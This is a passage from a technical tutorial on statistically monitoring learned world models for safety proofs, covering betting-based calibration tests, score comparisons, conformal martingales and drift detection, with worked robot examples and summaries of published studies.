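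As with likelihood ratios, a monitor can average the e-detectors for several wind strengths and keep the same threshold, so nobody has to specify the wind's strength in advance. The bets don't need a complete probability model either. Shin and colleagues monitored the point differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that, before the change, the average difference was at most −1 and no difference exceeded 80 points in either direction. One fair bet under these assumptions pays 1 + 0.01 · (difference + 1), which is 1.10 for a win by nine points and 0.90 for a loss by eleven. With more elaborate bets and a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, their detector raised the alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. Monitors for safety certificates use similar bets, because a certificate also limits only an average.

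## Testing the model's probabilistic forecasts

A trained network issues a forecast before each observation, so its forecasts can be tested even though it may contain no table of transition probabilities that an engineer could check. In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a forecaster only by the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed, which he called the prequential principle. Under this principle, it doesn't matter how the forecaster produced its forecasts or what it would have forecast if events had gone differently.

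### Calibration and the probability integral transform

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases, for every p it uses often. If a robot's model gives a 10% chance of slipping on each of 200 moves, about 20 slips would fit the forecasts, while 30 would cast doubt on them. Dawid proved in 1982 that forecasts equal to the true probabilities are calibrated in the long run, whatever process generates the data.

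Statisticians test forecasts of measured quantities with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the one observed. If the model forecasts a temperature with a normal distribution of mean 20 and standard deviation 2, and the thermometer shows 22, the PIT is 0.84. If the forecasts are correct, the PIT is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Forecasts that are too low shift PIT values towards 1, and forecasts that are too narrow produce too many values near 0 and 1.

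When there are only a few possible outcomes, the monitor draws the PIT at random from the range assigned to the observed outcome. For a right move on the line, a slip leads to the lower-numbered cell, so its PIT lies between 0 and 0.25, and the PIT for a success lies between 0.25 and 1. For a left move, a success gives a value below 0.75 and a slip gives one above. If the agent moves left and right equally often in the strong wind, 38% of the values lie above 0.75 and only 12% below 0.25. The PIT can therefore detect the wind when the overall success rate can't, because it takes the direction of each move into account.

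### Betting on each forecast

Suppose the model gives an event probability p and a gambler believes the probability is r. A bet that pays r/p if the event happens and (1 − r)/(1 − p) if it doesn't is fair under the model. If events forecast at 10% actually happen 15% of the time, the bet for r = 0.15 pays 1.5 or 0.944, and its growth rate is

0.15 × log 1.5 + 0.85 × log 0.944 ≈ 0.0122.

The wealth reaches 20, the alarm threshold for α = 0.05, after about 245 forecasts. By then about 37 events have happened, compared with about 25 under the model's forecasts. A gambler who doesn't know that events happen 15% of the time, and spreads their starting wealth evenly over all rival probabilities from 0 to 1, needs about 465 forecasts to reach the same threshold.

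A model rarely repeats the same forecast hundreds of times, so the gambler can instead multiply the odds of every forecast by a constant. For example, a factor of 1.59 raises a 10% forecast to 15% and a 50% forecast to 61%. This lets the gambler combine evidence from high and low forecasts to test whether the model underestimates a risk. The bet remains valid if the true risk is below the forecast, so it suits a proof that needs only an upper limit on the risk.

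In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) construct bets on the PIT. Any probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 is a fair bet against uniformity, since its average there is 1. They fit the density to earlier PIT values with either beta distributions or a more flexible kernel estimate. In simulations with 360 forecasts, their tests had about as much power as standard tests run only once on the data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting biased forecasts but worse at detecting a wrong spread.

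They also applied the tests to forecasts for 22 German weather stations. In Schwerin, the PIT values of the 24-hour wind-speed forecasts look nearly uniform over the whole period, and the gambler's wealth ends near zero. But at the end of 2011 the wealth was above 10 million. The forecasts were biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards. Rejecting the forecasts in 2011 would have been statistically valid, while a single test at the end would have missed the fault.

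### Forecasts that overlap

Suppose the model forecasts at every step whether a gust will come within the next three steps. A single gust can then make three forecasts come true. If three forecasts of 10% all depend on the same gust, multiplying the three bets gives an average payoff of

0.1 × 1.5³ + 0.9 × 0.944³ ≈ 1.10.

The gambler's wealth would tend to grow even if every forecast were correct. Each bet is fair given what the gambler knew when the model issued the forecast, but the gambler has to place the second and third bets before the first is settled.

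For forecasts h steps ahead, Arnold and colleagues use h gamblers. With h = 3, the first gambler bets on forecasts 1, 4, 7 and so on, and each bet is settled before the gambler places the next one. The average of the three wealths is valid evidence at any time fixed in advance. For an alarm that can come at any time, the monitor averages each gambler's highest wealth so far and multiplies the threshold by e · log h, where e is Euler's number. For three gamblers, this raises a threshold of 20 to about 60. Because the threshold is higher and each gambler bets on only a third of the forecasts, detection takes roughly four times as long as with independent forecasts that carry the same evidence.

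Another valid method is to count every unsettled bet at its lowest possible payoff, but this can be very conservative. If the model also provides one-step forecasts, testing those is simpler.

### Estimating how good the forecasts are

A gambler's wealth measures the evidence that the forecasts are wrong, not the size of the error. Henzinger and colleagues estimate the quality of the forecasts with what they call an alignment monitor, which uses a scoring rule to give each forecast a number once the outcome is known. The Brier score takes the difference between each possible outcome's forecast probability and 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, then adds up the squares of these differences. It ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

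The monitor estimates the average expected score, which is the expected score of each forecast under the true distribution, averaged over all steps so far. The estimate is the average of the observed scores, plus or minus

ε = [√(2.13 · N · g + 1.76 · σ² · g²) + 1.33 · σ · g] / t,

where g = 2 · log(π(1 + log N)/√6) + log(2/δ).

Here t is the number of steps and σ is the range of the score. N is the larger of 1 and the sum of squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it. The published formula has log N in place of 1 + log N, so it breaks down when N is close to 1. These intervals form a confidence sequence with error probability δ, regardless of how the environment behaves.

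On the line, the model's forecast for a right move scores 0.125 after a success and 1.125 after a slip, which averages 0.375 when the line is calm. In the strong wind, the average improves to 0.175 even though the model is now wrong, because right moves have become more predictable. An engineer therefore has to compare the estimate with 0.375, the score expected under the model. With δ = 0.05, the interval excludes this value after about 190 moves in the wind, whereas a likelihood-ratio test designed for this wind needs 21. If the wind rises after 1,000 calm moves, the average expected score over all moves has fallen only to 0.357 after another 100 moves.

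Kurečka and colleagues point out that the alignment monitor estimates an average score and doesn't test whether the environment is consistent with the model. A second version comes closer to such a test by estimating the difference in average score between the model and a reference model. Henzinger and colleagues tried it on eight Markov chains from a standard benchmark collection, with five runs of up to 1,000 steps for each comparison. They corrupted the transition probabilities in two ways:

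- When they replaced each probability with its reciprocal and rescaled, so that rare transitions became common, the monitor found the corrupted model worse than the true one after 29 to 52 observations on average.
- When they added noise to every entry, the monitor needed 71 to 105 observations in five of the chains and reached no decision in the other three.

In four of the eight chains, the noisy model did worse than even a reference that gives every possible successor the same probability. Each step takes about 260 microseconds to compute with a million possible outcomes.

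A third version gives some predictions more weight. In one example, safety depends on the system never leaving a certain set of states, and departures from the set count 20 times as much as moves within it. This version distinguished the model from the true environment sooner than the unweighted one. The engineer has to choose the weights by hand, because Henzinger and colleagues have no general method for deriving them from a specification.

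### Does a rival model now do better?

The comparison of two models uses a method that Choe and Ramdas (2021) developed in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*. Let d be the model's Brier score minus the rival's at each step, so that positive values favour the rival. Then

exp(λ · Σd − ψ(λ) · V), with ψ(λ) = (−log(1 − cλ) − cλ)/c²,

is an e-process for the hypothesis that the rival's forecasts have been no better on average at any time so far. V is the sum of squared differences between each d and the average before it, c is twice the largest possible size of d, and λ is a number between 0 and 1/c that sets the size of the bet. In the strong wind, a rival that forecasts success at 95% gains 0.08 per right move on the calm model. With the best λ, the e-process reaches 20 after about 89 moves.

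Choe and Ramdas compared the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds had the better average score over most of that period.

Choe and Ramdas distinguish this hypothesis about the average from a stronger one, under which the rival is no better at any single step. Suppose the rival is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days. A good test would reject the stronger hypothesis, although anyone choosing between the two models should keep the original. They therefore prefer to test the average.

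The stronger hypothesis is the relevant one for invalidating a world model, because if the model's probabilities are true, no rival has a better expected score at any step. An expected advantage on Sundays alone therefore proves the model wrong. The monitor can also start a new comparison at every step and add up the results, as e-detectors do, so that old data from the calm line don't delay detection. The engineer should still use the average to choose a replacement model.

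As with Bayesian posteriors, the winner of such a comparison may still be wrong, and a tie doesn't show that the model is correct. For example, if moves to the right succeed 85% of the time, forecasts of 75% and 95% have the same expected Brier score because both are off by 10 percentage points.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose a delivery robot slips at 18% of its wet crossings and 2% of its dry ones, and the two kinds are equally common and randomly ordered. A model that always forecasts 10% is perfectly calibrated. If a proof requires the risk to stay below 12% at every crossing, a calibration test can't detect that half the crossings exceed that limit. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) makes the more general point that both truthful forecasts and coarser ones can pass a calibration test.

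The PIT has a similar weakness. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who knows the correct normal distribution but mixes it in equal parts with a copy shifted up or down at random. The PIT is still uniform, even though every forecast is wrong. With one-step forecasts, this can happen only if they use information besides past observations, such as the output of a weather simulation.

One reply is to give the gambler more information than the forecast. A gambler who sees whether the next crossing is wet and knows the two slip rates gains 0.040 nats per crossing, reaching a wealth of 20 after about 74 crossings. Another reply is to compare scores, because proper scoring rules also reward forecasts that separate risky cases from safe ones. Both replies require someone to think of the wet floor, or at least record it.

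### Forecasters that adapt to the test

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the world can pass a calibration test on every possible sequence of outcomes if they can choose their forecasts partly at random. One method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each forecast value, the forecaster tracks the excess, which is the number of events that happened when they used that value minus the number expected.

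1. If the excess is zero for some value, they forecast that value.
2. Otherwise the excess is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, so it must change sign between two neighbouring values. They pick one of the two at random, each with a probability proportional to the size of the other's excess.

Whatever the next outcome is, its expected effects on the two excesses almost cancel. In the long run, the forecasts are calibrated to within roughly the spacing of the grid, as long as the outcome can't depend on the random choice.

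A world model that recalibrates itself can have a similar effect unintentionally. Suppose the strong wind rises and an update rule moves the forecast for right moves evenly from 75% to 95% over the next 50 moves. Even a gambler who knows the wind exactly gains only about 2.9 nats on average before the forecast reaches 95%, just short of the 3.0 needed for an alarm at α = 0.05. After that, the gambler can gain nothing more because the forecast is correct, but the safety proof still relies on the old figure of 75%.

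More sophisticated tests of the forecasts don't solve the general problem. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) reports that a forecaster who knows the test in advance can manipulate prequential tests, which use only the outcomes and the forecasts issued along the way. For example, a forecaster who knows a gambler's betting strategy can look for a forecast on which the gambler would not bet. Choe and Ramdas include a "defensive" forecaster of this kind as a baseline. Its forecasts for the 2019 World Series were hardly more informative than a coin toss, giving the Washington Nationals between a 49.1% and a 51.6% chance of winning each game.

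Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that cannot be manipulated, but it gives up the prequential principle. The forecaster must announce a complete theory before any data arrive, with a forecast for every possible history. The tester fixes a list of outcome sequences and surrounds each with a neighbourhood of sequences that begin the same way, narrow enough that the theory gives all the neighbourhoods together very little probability. The tester repeats this with ever narrower neighbourhoods, and the test rejects the theory if the data fall into one of them every time. A true theory passes with probability 1, but for every random method of choosing theories there are sequences on which the method is certain to fail.

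Those sequences form a large set in a topological sense, but they may be improbable. For any finite list of possible worlds, an ignorant forecaster can find a random method that is very likely to pass the test in all of them. The test is also hard to apply to a trained network because it requires the network's forecasts for histories that never happened.

An engineer has an easier option, because the aim is to check a particular proof rather than to judge a forecaster's knowledge. The monitor can run a frozen copy of the model used in the proof and bet against its forecasts, while the robot acts on the recalibrated ones. In the strong wind, the frozen copy still forecasts 75%, so each right move adds 0.144 nats of evidence on average for a gambler who bets on the recalibrated forecast of 95%.

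## Conformal martingales for when the model gives no usable probabilities

All the monitors so far bet against probabilities supplied by the model. A learned simulator that predicts the next camera frame may supply none, or only a density over millions of pixels that nobody trusts. Models that produce text have the same problem. But an engineer can measure how far each predicted frame is from the real one, and may have a reference period, such as a week of supervised operation, when everything seemed stable. Conformal martingales test whether new data still look like the old, without a probability model for either. If a fault was already present during the reference period, the test treats it as normal.

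### Ranking each observation among the earlier ones

The hypothesis is that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that for any number of them, every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from any fixed distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next. In an infinite stream, exchangeability is nearly equivalent to independent sampling from a fixed distribution, because Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable stream is a mixture of streams sampled that way.

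A nonconformity score measures how strange an observation looks among the others. For a simulator, it could be the prediction error. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2019) scores images of handwritten digits by dividing the distance to the nearest image with the same label by the distance to the nearest image with a different label. A 4 that is closer to some 9 than to any other 4 scores above 1.

The conformal p-value of the nth observation is

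p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / n,

where the counts cover the first n observations, including the new one, and u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the p-values for five prediction errors, with u = 0.5 each time to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Prediction error | Higher scores so far | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.5/1 = 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 |
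| 0.20 | 2 | 2.5/3 = 0.83 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1.5/4 = 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.5/5 = 0.10 |

The last error is by far the largest, but after only four others it can't count as very unusual. After 999 stable frames, the same error would have a p-value below 0.001.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a variant that compares every new observation with one fixed reference sample. Each p-value is valid by itself, but they all depend on the same sample, so a gambler can't simply multiply bets on them. A conformal martingale instead adds each observation to the reference sample after the gambler has bet on it.

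### Why the gambler may see only the p-values

Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Given the first n observations without their order, each is equally likely to have arrived last. The last one is therefore equally likely to have any rank, and u spreads its p-value evenly over the interval for that rank, so the p-value is uniform. Whatever the last observation was, the others are still equally likely to have come in any order, so the previous p-value is uniform too. Repeating this argument back to the first observation proves the claim.

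A gambler can therefore bet on the p-values as on any forecast with a known distribution, but must not look at the data behind them. Exchangeability allows the next score to have any distribution, including one that almost always produces a particular value. If the gambler sees the scores, a fair bet can then pay no more than 1 on any outcome, as when the success probability was constant but unknown. If the payoffs must also average exactly 1, they always equal 1, and the wealth never changes.

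Bets on ranks avoid this because they are fair on average over all possible pasts. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 100, and the first three are 2, 5 and 9. Someone who knew the distribution and these scores would give the fourth a 91% chance of being the highest so far. A gambler who sees only the p-values doesn't know that the first three were so low, and must give it a 25% chance.

An alarm at a wealth of 1/α has a false-alarm probability of at most α, even if an operator watches the camera. But Choe and Ramdas warn in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) that the wealth may not be valid evidence if someone chose when to stop by looking at the raw data. So an operator who stops the test because of something in the frames can't report the wealth at that moment as an e-value.

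### Bets on small p-values

As with PIT values, any probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 is a fair bet. For c between 0 and 1, the power bet pays c · p^(c−1), which is largest when p is small. With c = 0.5, it pays 5 for p = 0.01 and only 0.5 for p = 1. A gambler who doesn't know how strange the new data will look can divide the starting wealth among several values of c. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas call the total wealth a conformal mixture martingale.

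*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a more cautious strategy throughout, the Simple Jumper. It starts by splitting the wealth equally among three accounts, which are multiplied by 1.5 − p, 1 and 0.5 + p after each observation. The first bets on small p-values, the second doesn't bet, and the third bets on large ones. Before each observation, the gambler takes 1% of every account and shares the total equally among the three. An account that has lost nearly everything can therefore recover when the data change.

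Suppose the camera lens gets dirty after a long stable period, and the next six frames have the p-values in this table. Both gamblers start with a wealth of 1.

| p-value | Payoff of power bet (c = 0.5) | Wealth with power bet | Wealth with Simple Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 2.50 | 4.17 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.17 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 20.8 | 1.64 |
| 0.16 | 1.25 | 26.0 | 2.05 |
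| 0.36 | 0.83 | 21.7 | 2.28 |

The power bet passes the threshold of 20 (for α = 0.05) at the fourth frame, but on stable data it loses an average of 0.19 nats per frame. The Simple Jumper can lose a large part of its wealth on a single frame, but in the long run it loses at most about 0.007 nats per frame, because the account that doesn't bet never shrinks by more than 0.7% per frame.

The Simple Jumper can also miss changes completely. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) notes that its bets are straight lines, so they react only to a shift in the average p-value. If new p-values cluster at both ends of the range, the average stays at 0.5. The paper therefore adds curved bets built from polynomials. One of them multiplies the martingale by 1.7 for p-values of 0.05 and 0.95, and by 0.5 for a p-value of 0.5. No bet can detect a change that leaves the p-values uniform.

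### When the new data become normal

In 2003, Vovk and two colleagues proposed betting on conformal ranks. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) applied the idea to change detection, because engineers usually don't know the distributions that the classical CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures require.

The wealth of a single conformal martingale falls for as long as the data are stable, as a single running sum does. Vovk and colleagues therefore measure how much the wealth S has grown since an earlier time. Their CUSUM version raises an alarm when the largest ratio S_n/S_i over all earlier times i reaches a threshold. Their Shiryaev–Roberts version uses the sum of these ratios instead. In both versions, the average run length is at least the threshold.

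In a test on wine data, a prediction algorithm learned to predict quality ratings from 1,000 white wines. The monitor then saw another 1,000 white wines, followed by red ones. With a neural network and the signed prediction error as the score, the median delay in detecting the change was 55 wines for both the single martingale and CUSUM, and 51 for Shiryaev–Roberts. With a random forest, the single martingale needed 70 wines with the signed error but 222 with its absolute value. The delay was 29 wines with a score that used only the distance to the nearest wine in the training set.

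So the score mattered far more than the procedure. But the experiment was unlikely to show a large benefit from CUSUM, because the thresholds differed (100 for the single martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and 1,000,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts) and the Simple Jumper loses little of its value over 1,000 stable observations. The score that detected the change fastest also doesn't use the quality ratings, so it would raise an alarm about unfamiliar wines even if the predictions for them were still accurate.

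In some of their runs, the evidence stopped growing after a few hundred red wines because each new observation joins the pool against which later ones are ranked. Suppose every new score is higher than all 1,000 old ones. The first new p-value is below 0.001, but after 1,000 new observations the p-values are spread between 0 and 0.5, and after 3,000 between 0 and 0.75. The monitor therefore has to raise the alarm before new observations make up too much of the pool.

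Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that detection can be impossible when the reference period is short. If the change comes after 50 observations, only the first 50 values distinguish the stream from one that followed the new distribution all along, and waiting longer provides no more data from the old distribution. For any fixed time of change, no detector that works for all distributions and limits false alarms over its lifetime can be certain to detect every change.

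### How slow the standard methods can be

Another problem is that a single martingale detects late changes slowly, with a delay proportional to the time already elapsed. In one example by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, scores are uniform before the change and tilt towards high values afterwards, and the gambler places the ideal bet for the new distribution. This bet loses 0.041 nats per stable observation on average and gains at most 0.459 nats from any one observation. After 10,000 stable observations the gambler has lost about 413 nats, so recovery takes at least 900 new observations, however favourable they are.

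The ratios S_n/S_i solve this for a gambler who always places the same bet, but not for one who mixes bets. Suppose half the starting wealth goes to the right bet for the coming change and half to a milder bet in the opposite direction. On stable data, the right bet loses 0.031 nats more per observation than the milder one. After 10,000 observations it holds about e⁻³⁰⁹ of the total wealth, so the ratios almost entirely measure the growth of the milder bet. After the change, the right bet gains on the milder one by about 0.09 nats per observation, so it needs about 3,400 observations to catch up.

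Bhattacharyya and Ramdas place the change at √γ, where γ is the required run length, so the delay in this example is at least of order √γ. With γ = 10⁸, the change comes after 10,000 observations, while the benchmark log γ / D is only about 450. Here D is again the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old.

### Restarting the mixture, with weights

Their remedy is to start a new gambler at every step, who divides a starting wealth of 1 among the bets in the original proportions. The monitor multiplies the wealth of the gambler who starts at step k by a weight w_k, then either adds up the results or takes the largest. As with other e-values, the weights determine the type of error guarantee. Weights that add up to 1, with an alarm threshold of 1/α, limit the lifetime probability of a false alarm to α. Weights of 1, with a threshold of γ, give an average run length of at least γ.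 For conformal martingales, both guarantees hold whatever the distribution of the stable data.

The delay also depends on the score. If a score reduces an image to one number, the divergence between old and new scores is at most the divergence between old and new images. It is equal only if the score determines the likelihood ratio of the two distributions, which nobody knows in advance. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore learn a better ranking as the data arrive:

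1. They cut the stream into short blocks and make a histogram of the ranks in each block.
2. During the next block, they reorder the rank positions so that the ones that were most common in the previous block count as highest.
3. The gamblers bet on high ranks. After a change, the common ranks end up at the top, wherever they were originally.

The reordering may use only earlier ranks, not the observations themselves. Otherwise, a score could give 0 to every value seen before and 1 to any other value, which would rank each new measurement highest even on stable data.

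With this method, the detection delay is about log T / D for a change at time T under a lifetime limit, and about log γ / D under a run-length target. Both match the lower bounds to first order, so for late changes, not knowing either distribution adds no first-order delay, provided the initial score keeps all the information in the data.

But this first-order result is a poor guide to performance at realistic run lengths. The number of histogram bins in the published schedule is at most the eighth root of log γ, rounded down to a power of two. It exceeds 1 only when log γ reaches 256, a run length of about 10¹¹¹. With one bin, the histogram is flat and the ranks keep their original order, so the method learns nothing at any realistic setting. An engineer can use more bins and longer blocks without affecting the false-alarm limit, but the delay theorem doesn't cover that version.

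### The simulation

The simulations by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas test restarting with a fixed score and no learning. The observations are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean rises from 0 to 1.2. Both detectors use the power bet with c = 0.15 and α = 0.05. There are 50 streams for each change time, and each stream is six times as long as the time before its change.

| Stable observations before the change | Detected by restarted method | Median delay of restarted method | Detected by single martingale |
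|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | none within 1,250 | 0% |
| 500 | 68% | 37.5 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 37 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 34.5 | 0% |

In their plots, the gap between the two methods reaches a factor of about 350. This factor depends on when the simulation stopped, because the single martingale's delay is counted only up to the end of the stream. A gentler bet would also have narrowed the gap. With c = 0.15, the single martingale loses 1.05 nats per stable observation and at first gains only about 0.28 per shifted one, so it would need at least 3.7 times as many shifted observations as stable ones to recover.

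The first row shows how much the restarted method depends on a long reference period. In 72% of those runs, the new data filled the pool before the evidence reached the threshold.

### Tolerating a known shift in the inputs

Some changes in the data are harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. If the patients become somewhat younger, exchangeability no longer holds, but the model may work as well as before. A monitor should then adapt, and raise an alarm only if the relation between patients' data and their risk changes.

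The method weights each old observation in proportion to how much more common inputs like it have become. Suppose a robot's reference period contains 80 daytime frames and 20 night frames, and every night frame has a larger prediction error than any daytime frame. The robot now works half the time at night. If a new night frame has a typical error for night, about 10 of the 100 old frames have larger errors, so its ordinary p-value is about 0.10. Night frames have become 2.5 times as common (50% instead of 20%), so the weighted p-value is 10 × 2.5/100 = 0.25. This is correct for the new mixture because a quarter of all frames now have a larger error.

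If the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and the weights are right, the weighted p-values are again independent and uniform, so the same bets and thresholds apply. An alarm means that one of these two conditions fails. In practice, the weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. A second martingale, computed from the inputs alone, triggers this adaptation and gives a first indication of what kind of change caused an alarm.

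WATCH then stops adding observations to the reference pool to save computation. Later p-values all use the same fixed pool, so they are no longer exactly independent, and the false-alarm limit holds only approximately.

In data from a survey of medical expenses, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs harmlessly after 500 observations. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while the weighted one did not. On images with increasing brightness distortion, averaged over five runs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm at the first two levels but did at the most severe one.

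They also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three data sets and compared the delays with those of a 2021 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks how often outcomes fall outside the model's prediction intervals. The table gives mean delays over 200 runs.

| Data set | Weighted martingale, false-alarm limit 1% | Interval tracking, same limit | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts, run length 20,000 | Interval tracking, same run length |
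|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale is more than three times as fast under the lifetime limit, but under the run-length target its advantage is much smaller, and for bike rentals it disappears. The weights add almost no delay compared with the ordinary martingale.

WATCH treats a shift as harmless when the errors stay within the range predicted from the reweighted data, but such a shift can still invalidate a safety proof that relies on the world model. If the proof assumed that the robot meets night conditions at most 20% of the time, a shift to 50% breaks it, however well the simulator predicts night frames. In that case, the engineer should also run the martingale that uses only the inputs and treat its alarm as a warning about the proof.

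### When the order carries information

The most serious limitation for world models is that a Markov process is generally not exchangeable, even when the model of it is exactly right. The next state depends on the current one, so reordering the record usually changes its probability.

Suppose an agent on the calm line always tries to move right and visits cells 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Eight of its nine moves succeed. The model gives eight or more successes a probability of 30%, so nothing is wrong. But with the cell number as the score, most positions are the highest so far. A gambler who uses the power bet with c = 0.5, and u = 0.5 throughout, reaches a wealth of 21 at the tenth position and raises a false alarm at α = 0.05.

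The weighted p-values don't solve this. Their theory allows the next observation to depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this restriction in a corrected version of their paper, after finding a counterexample with three observations. A Markov process violates it because the next cell depends on which cell came last.

An engineer can sometimes choose a score that removes the dependence. On the calm line, each attempt to move right has the same probability of slipping at every position, independently of the other attempts, so the record of successes and slips is exchangeable even though the positions are not. A simulator's prediction errors can still be dependent. If the sun shines into the camera for 50 frames, it may cause 50 large errors in a row, which the martingale would count as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

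A safer choice is to use one score per trip, such as the average prediction error between start and target. Trips are exchangeable if the robot always starts from the same state, follows the same policy and carries nothing over from one trip to the next. Detection is slower, because a detector that needs 40 observations then needs 40 trips. If the robot changes its policy as it learns, the distribution of its data also changes, so even the trips are no longer exchangeable.

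## Slow drift and changes of unknown form

The wind on the line rises in a single step and then stays constant, but other departures from a model are gradual or intermittent. For example, a motor wears out over months, a sensor slowly loses its calibration, or a fault comes and goes. The usual monitor for a learned world model requires no assumptions about the form of the change and raises an alarm whenever the prediction error passes a threshold.

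### Alarms on the size of the error

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, built such a monitor from DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that trains a controller together with a world model. At each step the world model predicts the next 16 observations. Once those steps have passed, the monitor averages the absolute errors of those predictions. When they raised gravity by 50% in a simulated walking task, the walker kept falling and the average error rose with each fall. Hitting a real quadcopter with a broomstick also produced a clear peak in the error.

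Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to choose the threshold. The smoothed error peaked at about 1.5 while a simulated arm was picking up a ball, although nothing was wrong, and fell to about 0.4 once the arm held the ball in place. Domberg and Schildbach then tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint, and the error rose to about 1.0. Any threshold low enough to catch this fault would also have raised an alarm during the normal pick-up. They could not distinguish some other changes from noise in the average error, and they report no false-alarm rate.

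*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold from data. A technician remotely steers a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. An existing NVIDIA network compresses the camera images, and a small world model, trained on 83 recordings without failures, predicts the compressed images and gives a standard deviation with each prediction. The monitor averages these standard deviations, smooths the result over 50 steps and keeps the highest value in each recording. It raises an alarm if that value exceeds the 85% quantile of the same measure on a separate set of normal recordings.

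Fourteen normal recordings were randomly split 32 times into seven for calibration and seven for testing. On average, the monitor flagged 95.1% of nine failures, mostly dropped cables, and passed 87.9% of the normal test recordings. With the actual prediction error as the score, it flagged only 87.5% of the failures.

The false-alarm limit here applies to one recording at a time. If 12% of normal jobs raise an alarm, ten independent normal jobs have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm. Seven calibration recordings also can't support a much stricter limit, because a new normal recording has a one in eight chance of exceeding all seven. Ward and colleagues warn that wear and sensor drift weaken this guarantee, because they make later recordings no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

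### Small errors that persist

Suppose that while the model holds, the residual (a sensor reading minus the model's prediction) is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently at each step. A monitor that raises the alarm whenever a single residual is more than 3.89 from zero has an average run length of 10,000 steps between false alarms. It takes about five steps on average to detect a fault that moves the mean by 3, but about 2,800 to detect one that moves it by only 0.5, because residuals beyond 3.89 are still rare after such a small shift.

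A CUSUM built for a shift of 0.5 gains 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats per step and needs about 74 steps to detect it with the same guaranteed run length. A small shift appears as a slight bias across many readings, which the single-reading monitor never combines. Ward and colleagues' smoothing helps within a recording, but their monitor judges each recording separately, so it doesn't accumulate evidence of wear that slightly raises every score for weeks.

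### How fast a monitor can detect drift

Now let the mean drift by d standard deviations per step. After s steps it stands at d·s, and the KL divergence from the model is d²s²/2. The evidence after t steps is therefore about

Σ d²s²/2 ≈ d²t³/6, summed over s from 1 to t.

Setting this equal to log γ, where γ is the required run length, gives the delay:

t ≈ (6 log γ / d²)^(1/3).

With d = 0.001 and γ = 10,000, the delay is about 380 steps, by which time the mean has moved by 0.38 standard deviations. The monitor that checks single readings against a threshold of 3.89 takes about 1,020 steps on average, and the mean has moved by about one standard deviation by then.

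Because of the cube root, a stricter limit on false alarms increases the detection delay proportionally even less than it does for a sudden change. Making the run length a hundred times longer adds only about 55 steps. A drift ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect, or about 1,770 steps, but by then the mean has moved by only 0.18 standard deviations.

The formula describes a monitor that is given d and runs a separate test for every possible starting time. Page's recursion doesn't work here, because the rival's mean depends on when the drift began. An ordinary CUSUM for a constant shift of 0.25 does almost as well. Its sum tends to rise once the drift has passed 0.125, at step 125, and it raises the alarm within about 400 steps on average. An engineer therefore doesn't need a model of the drift, as long as the monitor adds up evidence and is tuned to a small enough shift.

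If a robust model allows any mean between −0.2 and 0.2, evidence starts to build up only at step 200, and the ideal monitor's delay grows to about 580 steps.

### When the reference drifts too

These delays assume that the monitor compares new readings with the original model. Many monitors compare them with recent data instead. Suppose a monitor compares the mean of the latest 100 readings with the mean of the previous 100. Under the same drift, the two means differ by 0.1 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. The comparison looks as normal at step 10,000, when the mean has moved 10 standard deviations, as it does at step 200.

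Longer windows make this drift easier to detect. With 1,000 readings in each window, the difference is 1.0 and its random error is only 0.045. But for any fixed window length, a slow enough drift goes undetected.

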